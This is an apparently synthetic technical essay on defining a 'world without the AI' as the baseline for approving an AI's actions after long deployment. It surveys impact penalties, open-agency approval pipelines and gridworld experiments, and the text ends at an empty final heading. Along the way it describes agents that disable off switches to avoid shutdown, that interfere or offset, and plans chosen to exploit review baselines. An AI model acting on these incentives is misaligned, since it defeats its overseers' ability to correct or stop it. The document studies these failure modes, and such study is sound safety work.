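# Defining the "world without the AI" after long AI deployment

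## How approving an AI's actions comes to need a world without it

In AI safety, a baseline is the state of the world, or the course of events, that people compare with the results of an AI's action to judge how much the action changed. The usual candidate is the world as it would be without the AI. When an AI first starts work, that world is easy to picture because it is roughly the current one. After years of work, it is much harder to picture, because people have retrained or forgotten what they knew, firms and public offices have reorganised around the system, and engineers have built things that only the system can run. Someone who has to approve the AI's next action, and asks how things would stand without the AI, is then asking about a world that nobody has seen, and it is not clear that the question identifies a single world.

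Reviewers could compare each action with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on, a world in which the AI does nothing at this one step, or the state of things on some fixed past date. A fourth view drops the no-AI world and has reviewers work from agreed limits and defaults. Most of the formal work on which comparison to use concerns penalties inside an AI agent's own objective. Its results apply to a person approving plans only under conditions that need to be stated explicitly.

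### The approval pipeline

An approval pipeline is a system in which some AI components propose plans, others evaluate them, people or an agreed procedure approve them, and further components carry them out. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes the general pattern and contrasts it with the older picture of a single agent with private goals and plans. In an open agency, people give their goals to generative models as prompts. The models return many different plans, most of which are immediately discarded. Independent critics compare the plans and help people choose. Agents with narrow tasks, schedules and budgets then carry out the chosen plan in increments, and separate monitoring guides its revision. Drexler has in mind jobs that require many skills over a long time, like building a factory or developing a drug. His framework defines roles but doesn't specify what fills them, so one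 very capable AI model could in principle fill them all.

A critic can rank five plans for a factory against each other without asking what happens if nobody builds one. Approval starts to need a world without the AI when "none of these" is an option, because somebody then has to say what that option leads to.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made the point explicit in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which divides the work more finely than Drexler does. AI services called modellers help people write a formal model of how the world behaves, and others called elicitors help them state what they want in the model's terms. A learning algorithm searches for policies (rules for what the system does in each situation) that score well on various weightings of those wishes, while a simulator supplies it with ways each policy could go wrong. A bargaining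 solver works out what every stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks a compromise in which no stakeholder could do better without making another worse off. Stakeholders then review reports on the proposed policy and on "the status-quo trajectory of the world", and decide by some collective procedure, such as a weighted majority vote, whether the policy is ready to deploy.

The second report is the baseline. It tells the stakeholders where the world is heading if they say no.

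At a first review, the world without the AI is fairly easy to define. The policy has never run, so the world without it is the present one carrying on, including whatever AI other people happen to be using. But davidad also suggests that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy a term of some decades. If the coalition meets again at the end of that term to approve a successor, its status-quo report will concern a world that has changed under the first policy for decades. The report could describe what would follow if the system stopped tomorrow, or how things would stand if the coalition had refused the first time. These forecasts are very different, and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

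### What became of the status-quo report

In March 2024, davidad added a note to the draft saying that it is largely superseded by his later programme thesis, which he wrote as a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He still regards the newer plan as an open agency architecture. The thesis keeps the comparison but moves it elsewhere.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, still has a point at which people say yes or no. He calls it the "sociotechnical gate": stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and make go/no-go decisions on every new deployment. What he gives them to work with is a set of quantitative safety guarantees, and a report on the status quo is no longer on the list. The world without the AI enters earlier, in the specification that the system must provably meet. His example, with the notation slightly simplified, is

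$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big[\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{AIController}, \omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v \mid \text{DoNothing}, \omega)\Big] < 10^{-4}.$$

Here ω is one way that everything unknown might turn out, and both runs of the world model use the same ω. The letter v ranges over people. So the condition allows at most a one in ten thousand chance that at least one person is harmed with the controller running who, under the same ω, would not have been harmed if it had done nothing.

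The formula is strict in one respect, because rescuing one person does not offset hurting another. But it becomes lax after long deployment, because it does not count people who would have come to harm either way. Suppose a town has come to depend on the controller for clean water, and many people would fall ill if it stopped. If DoNothing means that the controller stops, all of those people come to harm in the comparison world, so the formula ignores any harm the controller does to them. The more a town depends on the system, the easier the specification is to satisfy. The result depends on when the doing nothing begins, which the formula does not specify.

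The comparison has remained through changes of director and strategy. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on such a workflow less likely than before and shifts the effort towards verification tools and societal resilience. Her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

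### The baselines in words and symbols

A standard notation comes from work on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ when the agent acts throughout. If there is a superscript in brackets, the agent acts only up to the step it gives, then does nothing.

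- **Starting-state baseline**, $s_0$: the world as it was on the day of deployment. It is a special case of the **fixed-date baseline**, which takes the state of the world, or the tools available, on any chosen past date.
- **Never-deployed baseline**, $s_t^{(0)}$: the world as it would now be if nobody had ever switched the AI on. The technical papers call this the inaction baseline, and often model it as an agent that is on but does nothing at every step.
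- **Stepwise baseline**, $s_t^{(t-1)}$: the world as it would now be if the AI had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.
- **Withdrawal**, $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on: the course of events if the AI acts up to the present and then stops, after others have come to depend on it.

Withdrawal is close to the "future inaction baseline" described in a review of this literature, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023). *Low-impact agency* illustrates the baseline's main difficulty with a borrowed example of a self-driving car that will crash if it does nothing as it enters a bend. Doing nothing is therefore a poor standard of harmlessness for anything in the middle of a job.

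The four baselines have similar symbols but differ in how evidence bears on them. The starting state is in the past, and good records may describe it. Withdrawal is a possible future that somebody could bring about by switching the AI off. The never-deployed world did not happen, and nobody can now bring it about. Naiff and Goel describe this as the difference between counterfactual reasoning, about an event that has already happened, and causal reasoning, about one that has not. The stepwise baseline is similar to withdrawal, since both leave the AI idle in a world it has already shaped. They differ in how far ahead one looks, which matters because much more may go wrong in an idle year than in a single idle step.

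A badly chosen baseline can give an agent an incentive for two kinds of bad behaviour. *Interference* is blocking changes that the agent did not cause, because they count as deviations from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a dish of sushi is on its way to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalised for departing from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. *Offsetting* is undoing the effects of earlier actions, including wanted effects, to return to the baseline. In their example, a vase will smash when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The agent then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline world where the agent was never deployed.

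Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Naiff and Goel point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again. They worry about reversing changes made long ago, because people may have since made decisions that depend on those changes, and undoing them can do severe harm. Long deployment produces such changes, so the vase example is also relevant to institutions.

### A penalty and a judgement

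In the sushi and vase examples the baseline sits inside the agent's objective. At every step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. An agent that learns to make this total large will find whatever shrinks $d$, including tricks that the designer never wanted.

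A plan can come under the same pressure when it has to do well on a formal score. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, a later post, davidad proposes a score that penalises divergence from a status quo in which no powerful AI systems act. He then concedes that, by default, this gives the system an incentive to seize control of irrelevant variables so that they go as forecast. This is interference again, and it shows up here with a no-AI baseline, which ought to be free of it. The true never-deployed world would contain every change that other people make on their own account. A forecast of that world contains only the ones somebody foresaw, and so every surprise looks like a deviation. (davidad's remedy is to leave the forecast deliberately vague about human behaviour.)

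A reviewer's baseline works differently. The distance $d$ goes into a report, which a person reads before making a decision. If that decision never affects how the AI makes its plans, a bad baseline leads only to bad decisions. For the reviewer, interference means refusing a sound plan, or ordering a corrective one, because the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. Offsetting means welcoming a plan to remove a useful pumping station because the city would then look more as it did before the AI came. These are errors of judgement that nobody has an incentive to cause.

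The incentive returns as soon as somebody generates or selects plans to pass review. Training a planner on its record of approvals would do it, and so would drafting a hundred plans and submitting the three that a critic expects the board to like. Even if no component is trying to fool anyone, plans that exploit a weakness in the baseline will be selected more often than they would be by chance. Drexler's model discards most plans by design, so the critics' selection criteria matter a good deal. A commenter on his post raised a similar objection, that even mostly aligned components leave a pressure on the system as a whole, for instance towards winning larger budgets.

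davidad's answer, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, is to use people's reactions to simulated consequences only to discover safety properties that the specification forgot. Since the system then does not optimise for human approval, he argues, the standard mechanism that breeds human-fooling plans is absent. As far as it goes the argument seems right. It protects the reviewers, though, and leaves the specification under pressure. Among the training methods that Dalrymple considers is one that takes the cases in which a controller fails its specification and feeds them back as training data, and the specification in his example contains the do-nothing comparison. A flaw in that baseline is then something the training can find. For a pipeline of this kind the results about penalties carry over fairly directly. Where human reviewers judge plans that nobody has tuned to please them, the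 same results show only which mistakes to expect.

### A water network, with invented figures

Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible applications of her programme's tools. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an approval pipeline runs a city's water network. The pool of staff who could run the network by hand, without the AI, starts at 100. Reviewers approve 40 changes one after another, such as automating a pumping station or chlorine dosing. Each change shrinks the pool by 2%, as people lose practice or leave without a successor. Without the AI, ordinary retirement would still have shrunk the pool by 0.5% per step. The reviewers use the stepwise baseline with a tolerance of 2%, so they approve a change if it leaves the pool no more than 2% below where it would be had the AI done nothing at that step.

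Every change passes. At the first step the pool falls to 98, where doing nothing would have left 99.5, a gap of about 1.5%. The percentage gap is the same at every later step because the ratio is still 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. By the fortieth step, that gap is less than one person. But the gaps compound, so after forty steps the pool is 100 × 0.98⁴⁰, or 44.6, whereas it would be 100 × 0.995⁴⁰, or 81.8, if the AI had never been deployed.

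| Baseline at step 40 | Notation | Pool in the baseline | Shortfall of the actual pool (44.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | 100 | 55.4% |
| Never deployed | $s_{40}^{(0)}$ | 81.8 | 45.5% |
| Stepwise | $s_{40}^{(39)}$ | 45.3 | 1.5% |
| Withdrawal | $s_{40+k}^{(40)}$ | 44.6 at the moment of switching off | none at first |

All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 55.4% includes retirements that would have happened anyway, so it overstates the AI's effect. The 45.5% isolates the combined effect of the 40 changes, but calculating it requires the 0.5% rate, which the example stipulates. A real utility would have to estimate how its workforce would otherwise have developed during the years the AI was running the network. The reviewers only ever saw the 1.5%. The count would show no shortfall when the AI was withdrawn, because people would not lose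 their skills the moment it was switched off. The harm would appear in the water supply, because 44.6 people's worth of skill would have to run a network that the 40 changes had adapted to the AI.

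## The view that the right comparison is a world where the AI was never switched on

Measuring what an AI has changed requires separating its effects from what would have happened anyway. The never-deployed baseline does this by definition, because it compares two courses of events that differ only in whether somebody switched the AI on. Ordinary retirements and droughts appear in both and cancel out. Everything the AI caused remains in the difference, including what it caused twenty years ago. Each of the other baselines in the water example either includes changes the AI didn't cause or leaves out some that it did.

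The world would also keep changing without the AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines "baseline value" as the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and treats anything below it as harm. It calculates this value for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid where people have already brought things close to how they want them and keep bringing them closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the state of the world when the agent becomes available and 3.7 comes from improvements people would still have made. An agent that delivered a value of 5 would look successful if the comparison assumed that the world stayed in its starting state, even though people would have done better without the agent.

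Delayed effects are another reason to compare against a world where the AI was never deployed. Victoria Krakovna, lead author of the work on side effects described earlier, gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020). An agent is driving a car towards a red light and a pedestrian. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing carries it through the light and into the pedestrian. Under a stepwise baseline, the collision is now the default, so the agent gets no extra penalty for it. In the never-deployed world, the car never set off and the pedestrian is alive, so comparing against that world gives the agent a reason to brake. An AI that has run a public service for ten years may have caused many such effects that are yet to occur.

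### A signal through a noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, built an agent's objective around this baseline. They wanted a very powerful AI to stay harmless even with a crude goal such as making paperclips, because it would have a reason to leave the rest of the world alone. The agent maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures how far the world departs from one without the AI, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that departure. They put an upper bound on $u$ and make it fairly easy to get close to. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of disruption.

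One approach defines the world without the AI by making the AI's activation slightly uncertain. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. Low impact then means that the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. An earlier sketch of the approach, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, also relies on a random event with a small chance of undoing the AI's effect.

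The chance of failure has to be above zero because of how conditional probability works. The probability of a world $w$ given $\neg X$ is

$$P(w \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(w \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)},$$

and if $X$ is certain, the denominator is zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) meets the same difficulty in a proposal for an AI that estimates probabilities in answer to queries. If a query assumes something that contradicts the AI's training data, any answer can look valid. Any positive chance avoids the problem, however small, so the designers can still have an AI that almost certainly turns on. (If it didn't, they would probably just try again, a complication that Armstrong and Levinstein mostly leave for other work.)

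A reviewer ten years later faces a harder version of the problem, because all the current records show the AI at work and are therefore inconsistent with $\neg X$. Armstrong and Levinstein start from a prior, a probability distribution over worlds, in which the signal could still fail. A reviewer would have to do the same and then decide which later facts to put back in. For example, a drought in year six belongs in both worlds, but a suburb that developers built because the water supply had become so reliable probably belongs only in the world with the AI.

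Armstrong and Levinstein note that one could use a causal counterfactual instead of a conditional probability. A conditional probability is what one would expect on learning that the AI stayed off, while a causal counterfactual changes only the switch and keeps everything before it the same. For the noisy wire the two should nearly coincide, since a random fluctuation in a gas is evidence of very little else. But cities don't decide at random whether to deploy an AI. If a council votes against it, that is also evidence about the council's budget and politics, and perhaps about a scandal at the water company. A reviewer who wants the effect of the AI alone therefore needs the causal version.

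The design also includes a sealed box that hides from people whether the AI is running, so the AI can visibly change things only through its decisions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the idle AI in later versions of this baseline can influence the environment just by being present. In a real city that influence could be large. For example, apprentices might stop training as water engineers on the day the council announces the system, before the AI has proposed any changes, and a baseline that includes an idle AI would not count that loss.

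### Describing worlds by billions of variables

Every action has an enormous impact if we describe the world in full physical detail. Some particles move differently under $X$ than under $\neg X$, and the disturbance spreads, so no exact arrangement of the world is possible under both. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by coarse-graining. They describe each world $w$ by a long list of values, $V_w$, and count two worlds as the same if every value matches.

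Their sample variables are deliberately varied: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think designers would need millions, if not billions, of these variables to constrain a superintelligent AI. The AI only estimates how its actions would affect the variables, so nobody has to measure them. Designers must leave out variables too closely tied to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use.

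The list is meant to detect large disruptions. Hardly anyone cares about Io's rotation, but an AI would struggle to take over the world without disturbing some of a billion unrelated quantities. A reviewer of water projects needs a much shorter list of things people do care about, such as skills, outages and illness. Naiff and Goel borrow an example from Armstrong that shows why physical size is a poor guide to what belongs on the list. An AI might calculate that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if effects were measured by the mass displaced.

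No list will filter out every large effect of a small cause. For example, the AI might give a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and this might swing a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as high impact, because many other trivial things could have swung it. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes, as forecast in advance, rather than the outcomes themselves. Lindner and colleagues think this could help in chaotic environments, where any two single courses of events soon diverge, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

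### What the penalty measures

With the variables chosen, the penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The AI estimates how much its activation changes the probability of each possible combination of values. The penalty is the largest of these changes.

As written, the formula can give a very small $R$ when the list of variables is long, even if the AI has a great deal of control. Suppose the variables are 100 coin tosses, all fair without the AI, and the AI makes 50 of them land heads. Each full combination had a probability of $2^{-100}$ without the AI and has at most $2^{-50}$ with it, so $R$ is below $10^{-15}$. Taking the maximum over one variable at a time would give 0.5. That approach seems closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind, since they picture the variables as a box around the no-AI point and allow that softer versions of the formula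 could work.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that $R$ has no upper bound, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. In the invented water network, suppose that the only variable is the pool of staff who could run the network by hand, sorted into bands of ten, and that both forecasts are exact. For the first five changes, the pools with and without the AI are both in the top band, so $R$ is 0. At the sixth change, the pool with the AI falls to 88.6, against 97.0 without it, and $R$ jumps to 1. The two pools never share a band again, so $R$ stays at 1 and the other 34 changes add nothing to the penalty.

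Naiff and Goel restate the measure as an expected distance between the values themselves, which suits a reviewer better. At step 40 the distance is 81.8 − 44.6, or 37.2. It is the same however many approvals it took to cut the pool to 44.6, so nobody can shrink it by splitting a project into smaller parts. This may not hold if the work is split between several AIs, since Armstrong and Levinstein concede that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. The shortfall passes 10% at the seventh change, and a reviewer tracking it could have stopped there.

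Armstrong and Levinstein suggest other measures that keep the same baseline. One is how informative $X$ is. The impact is high if learning that the AI was on would change the expected value of the future under any of a large set of utility functions, whatever other facts one knew. Another is detectability, which is low for a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. An ideal reasoner receives randomly chosen data about the world, perhaps fifty years on, until the data are ten times likelier with the AI than without it, or the reverse. The less data it needs, the higher the impact. The printed formula sets $R$ equal to the share of data needed, so a designer would have to invert it before using it as a penalty. After long deployment, detectability doesn't help a reviewer, because a single invoice would reveal that the AI had been on. Informativeness remains more useful, since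 the utility functions can represent what residents care about.

The weight $\mu$ is hard to set for any of these measures. The obvious method is to start with $\mu$ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step down could take the AI from useless to dangerous. For a related penalty, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one calibrated during operation, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A person who reads $R$ in a report doesn't need $\mu$ but still has to decide how much a given shortfall matters.

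### Undoing changes that people rely on

The main objection to this baseline is offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues reproduced with the vase in a small simulation. The article *low impact*, from the reference site Arbital, gives a grimmer example in which an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

After long deployment there is far more to undo. Suppose a planner in the water pipeline had to keep the penalty small, and one of the variables was the number of stations that run automatically. Dismantling the automation would return that number to zero but wouldn't bring back the staff. A staff pool of 44.6 would have to run the network by hand, which takes many more people, while hospitals and suburbs depended on the supply. In the never-deployed world, a pool of 81.8 would have been running those stations.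 Undoing the changes therefore leads to a different world, which may be worse than both the present one and the one the planner was trying to restore.

Naiff and Goel warn that the incentive to reverse past actions applies regardless of the harm that reversing them may do. It covers even actions whose benefits outweighed the penalty at the time. In an approval pipeline, that should include every change the reviewers accepted. The system would be penalized at every later step for the effects of a change, even though the reviewers had already judged the change to be worth those effects.

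Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, such as a door the robot opened on its way to the shop, but undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase staying whole. In a causal graph of the task, these consequences are the nodes that follow from the goal state. A better baseline would keep the agent from interfering with them and let it undo its other effects. So far this works only for tasks with a definite goal state, and they leave the general case open. A water network has no such state because it has to run well every day.

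The distinction still helps a reviewer. Lost skills are a by-product of automating the stations, so a training programme to rebuild them would be desirable offsetting. A steadier supply is what the city wanted from the automation, and nobody should give it up just to get closer to the old world. But the distinction becomes a less reliable guide over time. Suppose the city sold the site of a disused station to pay for the new equipment, and people now live there. The sale was only a means to the task, so it counts among the things to undo, but undoing it would mean evicting the residents. The harm of reversing a change depends on who has come to rely on it, which can have little to do with the change's role in the original task.

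Vika proposes keeping the baseline and protecting the wanted effects through the task reward. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is whole, rather than only for lifting it off the belt, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harms in those states. They add that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent which keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid shutdown. Vika's fallback is to restart the baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. In a pipeline, this would mean restarting it at every approval. With forty approvals in forty steps, this is the same as the stepwise baseline, and the reviewers would again see 1.5% at each step.

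Armstrong and Levinstein allow a wanted effect by including it in both of the worlds they compare. To get a message $O$ out of a low-impact AI, they compare the world given $X$ and $O$ with the world given $\neg X$ and $O$, in which a random generator happened to produce the same message. Only the AI's other effects then count. In the pipeline, $O$ could be the forty approved changes, and in the comparison world the utility would have made the same changes without any AI. The planner would have no reason to undo them, but the comparison would also show no lost skills, because people would have lost them in that world too. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that their method does not make $O$ itself safe, and in the water example all of the harm comes from $O$. The method also needs $O$ to be possible without the AI, and perhaps nobody could have built the later stations unaided.

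Naiff and Goel consider a compromise that compares a whole multi-step plan with doing nothing from the plan's start. The agent then has a reason to offset only during the plan, when people have had little time to adapt. For the last ten water changes taken together, the shortfall would be 14.1%, much more than a stepwise review shows but well below the full 45.5%.

### Measuring the gap without trying to close it

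A defender of the baseline can reply that these problems arise only when agents gain by returning to it. A reviewer could calculate the 45.5% and report it without asking anyone to reduce it to zero. Vika similarly tells a commenter that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, and that its role is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could serve as a cue to ask people for feedback. *low impact* has a similar fallback, in which the measure alerts operators to a plan's largest effects.

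Marklund and colleagues go further and remove the reason to offset from the measure itself. They count performance $V$ as catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

Here $V^{\emptyset}$ is the baseline value, and $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of what people would have had without it. An agent that does better than the baseline incurs no penalty, so it has no reason to undo a benefit. The vase and cancer cure examples are problems only for measures that treat an improvement as a deviation. However, this measure requires somebody to specify what people value, which Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid by using billions of variables.

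The reply is therefore sound as a way of measuring, but it helps less with the next decision. Suppose that at step 41 the reviewers must choose between another automated station, which would take the pool to 43.7, and a training scheme that would raise it to 50. The never-deployed pool would by then be 81.4, so the gaps are 37.7 and 31.4, and training is better by 6.3. The difference would be the same against the starting state or any other fixed figure, because the reviewers subtract both options from the same number. The never-deployed figure is more useful for judging the approval procedure, because it shows how much smaller the pool is as a result of all the approvals together.

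Planners can still end up treating the figure as a target once they draft plans to pass review. If the board announces that it wants the shortfall below 30%, the quickest way to get there might be to put stations back under manual control so that staff regain practice, even if this makes the supply worse.

The figure is also sensitive to the assumed retirement rate, because a small error in the rate compounds over forty steps. If the true rate were 1% per step instead of 0.5%, the never-deployed pool would be 66.9 and the shortfall 33.4%. If nobody would have retired, the shortfall would be 55.4%.

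## The view that each action should be compared with doing nothing now

A reviewer who uses the stepwise baseline starts from the world as it is and asks what would follow if the AI took no action at this step, so the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct forty steps in which the AI never ran. The retirement rate in the water example still matters, because at 1% per step instead of 0.5%, the shortfall from a single change drops from 1.5% to 1.0%. But the city can check that rate by pausing new changes for one step and counting how many workers leave, whereas it can't check a forecast of how its workforce would have developed without the AI.

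The stepwise baseline also includes what people have done in response to the AI. It gives the agent no reason to remove the suburb that developers built around the reliable water supply, for example. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), who introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency*, link each baseline to an assumption about why the world suits people's goals. Comparing with the starting state assumes that people had arranged things well before the agent arrived. Comparing with the never-deployed world assumes that the processes then under way would have done so. The stepwise comparison assumes that people keep rearranging things as the agent acts, which is the most realistic of these assumptions after ten years of deployment.

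Turner and colleagues also point out that a stepwise penalty penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes an agent for doing nothing. Vika adds that one can work out the baseline from the previous state alone. A reviewer with patchy records of the past ten years could therefore still use it.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built the baseline into a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They note that designers often give an agent the wrong goal, and that the agent may do something irreversible before the designers correct it. A factory robot that spills paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers meant to give it. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

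The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|,$$

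and the agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

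The auxiliary functions don't have to describe anything that people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to make an agent avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it. That works on a small grid, where one badly placed crate gets in the way of almost every goal. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner doubts that the method would register a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the vase would never affect what the agent can achieve.

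A reviewer of the water network has a similar difficulty because the formula measures the agent's abilities. Automating a station may leave those unchanged or increase them while the staff lose theirs. To use the idea, the reviewer would have to replace the agent's attainable rewards with what the staff could achieve on their own.

### Inaction rollouts

The simplest form of the comparison misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give an example in which people will switch an agent off unless it disables the off switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still on. Disabling the switch at the first step secures that reward permanently. But an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so the two options have almost the same auxiliary value and the penalty is only 1. If disabling the switch were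 instead compared with being shut down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, as in their experiments, that is 250.

Inaction rollouts correct this. The designer uses a model of the world to simulate two futures. In one the agent takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and in the other it does nothing from the start. The designer then compares the resulting states, $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ and $s_{t+k}^{(t-1)}$. If the action puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the states at $k = 2$ differ even though the vase was intact when the agent let go of it.

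Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later time, and so miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times instead:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

where $V_x$ is the value of a state according to some standard $x$, such as how easily the agent can reach a particular state from it. The weights add up to 1 and shrink with distance, so a burst water main in twenty years still counts, but less than one next week.

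Lindner and colleagues object that a rollout of this kind lets an agent jump but not land, because the agent has to do nothing after its first action. Similarly, if a roadworks plan starts with digging up a street to replace a pipe, the rollout shows a hole that nobody ever fills. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next instead, which requires a reliable forecast of the agent's behaviour.

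### The gridworld experiments

In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the three main baselines in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Two of the gridworlds are the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt. In another, a box blocks the agent's way, and to take the shortest route to the goal, the agent must push the box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the last, which they took from Turner and colleagues, an off switch ends the run before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch.

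The researchers combined each baseline with three measures of distance: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Unreachability is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is how much less easily the agent can reach each state than it could from the baseline, averaged over all states. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For every combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected how safely it did the task. When scaled, a score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the bad behaviour that the gridworld was designed to detect.

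| Gridworld | Starting state | Never deployed | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Interference, except with unreachability | No interference | No interference |
| Vase | No offsetting | Offsetting with most measures | No offsetting |
| Box | Safe route, except with unreachability | Same | Same |
| Off switch | Left alone | Disabled if only losses count | Not tested |

In two of the gridworlds, an agent with a badly chosen baseline scored lower than an agent with no penalty. The agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant, where it mostly left the dish alone, and 0.98 with the vase. With relative reachability, the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score to 0. The never-deployed baseline lowered the vase score to 0 when the measure also counted how long it takes to reach a state.

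Some of the exceptions are weak evidence for the baseline. In the sushi restaurant, the unreachability penalty didn't make the agent interfere, because the agent could never return to the starting state and so received the maximum penalty whatever it did. With the never-deployed baseline, the agent didn't offset when the penalty counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it brought no penalty and left the agent nothing to offset.

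Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time. AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts achieved the best outcome in all five. The version with the never-deployed baseline put the vase back on the belt, and the version with the starting-state baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person. A version without rollouts disabled the off switch.

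The failures in these experiments are better evidence than the successes. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the combinations that scored 0 did so even with the best of eight weights. The stepwise baseline's successes there depended on using the hidden score to choose the weight and on a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing, neither of which is available in a city. Turner and colleagues kept the weight fixed, but the version of AUP that passed all five of their tests also had a perfect model of its gridworld.

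These results date from 2018 and 2019, and later researchers have mostly built on the stepwise baseline. Turner and two co-authors extended AUP to more complex environments in 2020. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the same two reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalises only harmful changes.

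Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a larger change. He combines five objectives, weighted so that deferring to people outranks low impact, and low impact outranks the task. His version of AUP works with the agent's beliefs about a world it sees only in part. In his one-step model, "doing nothing" is a notional action that leaves the world exactly as it is, and the agent can't choose it. Each action is therefore compared with a frozen present. In a busy city this would bring interference back, because anything other people did during the step would count as a change.

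### Why the baseline gives no reason to brake

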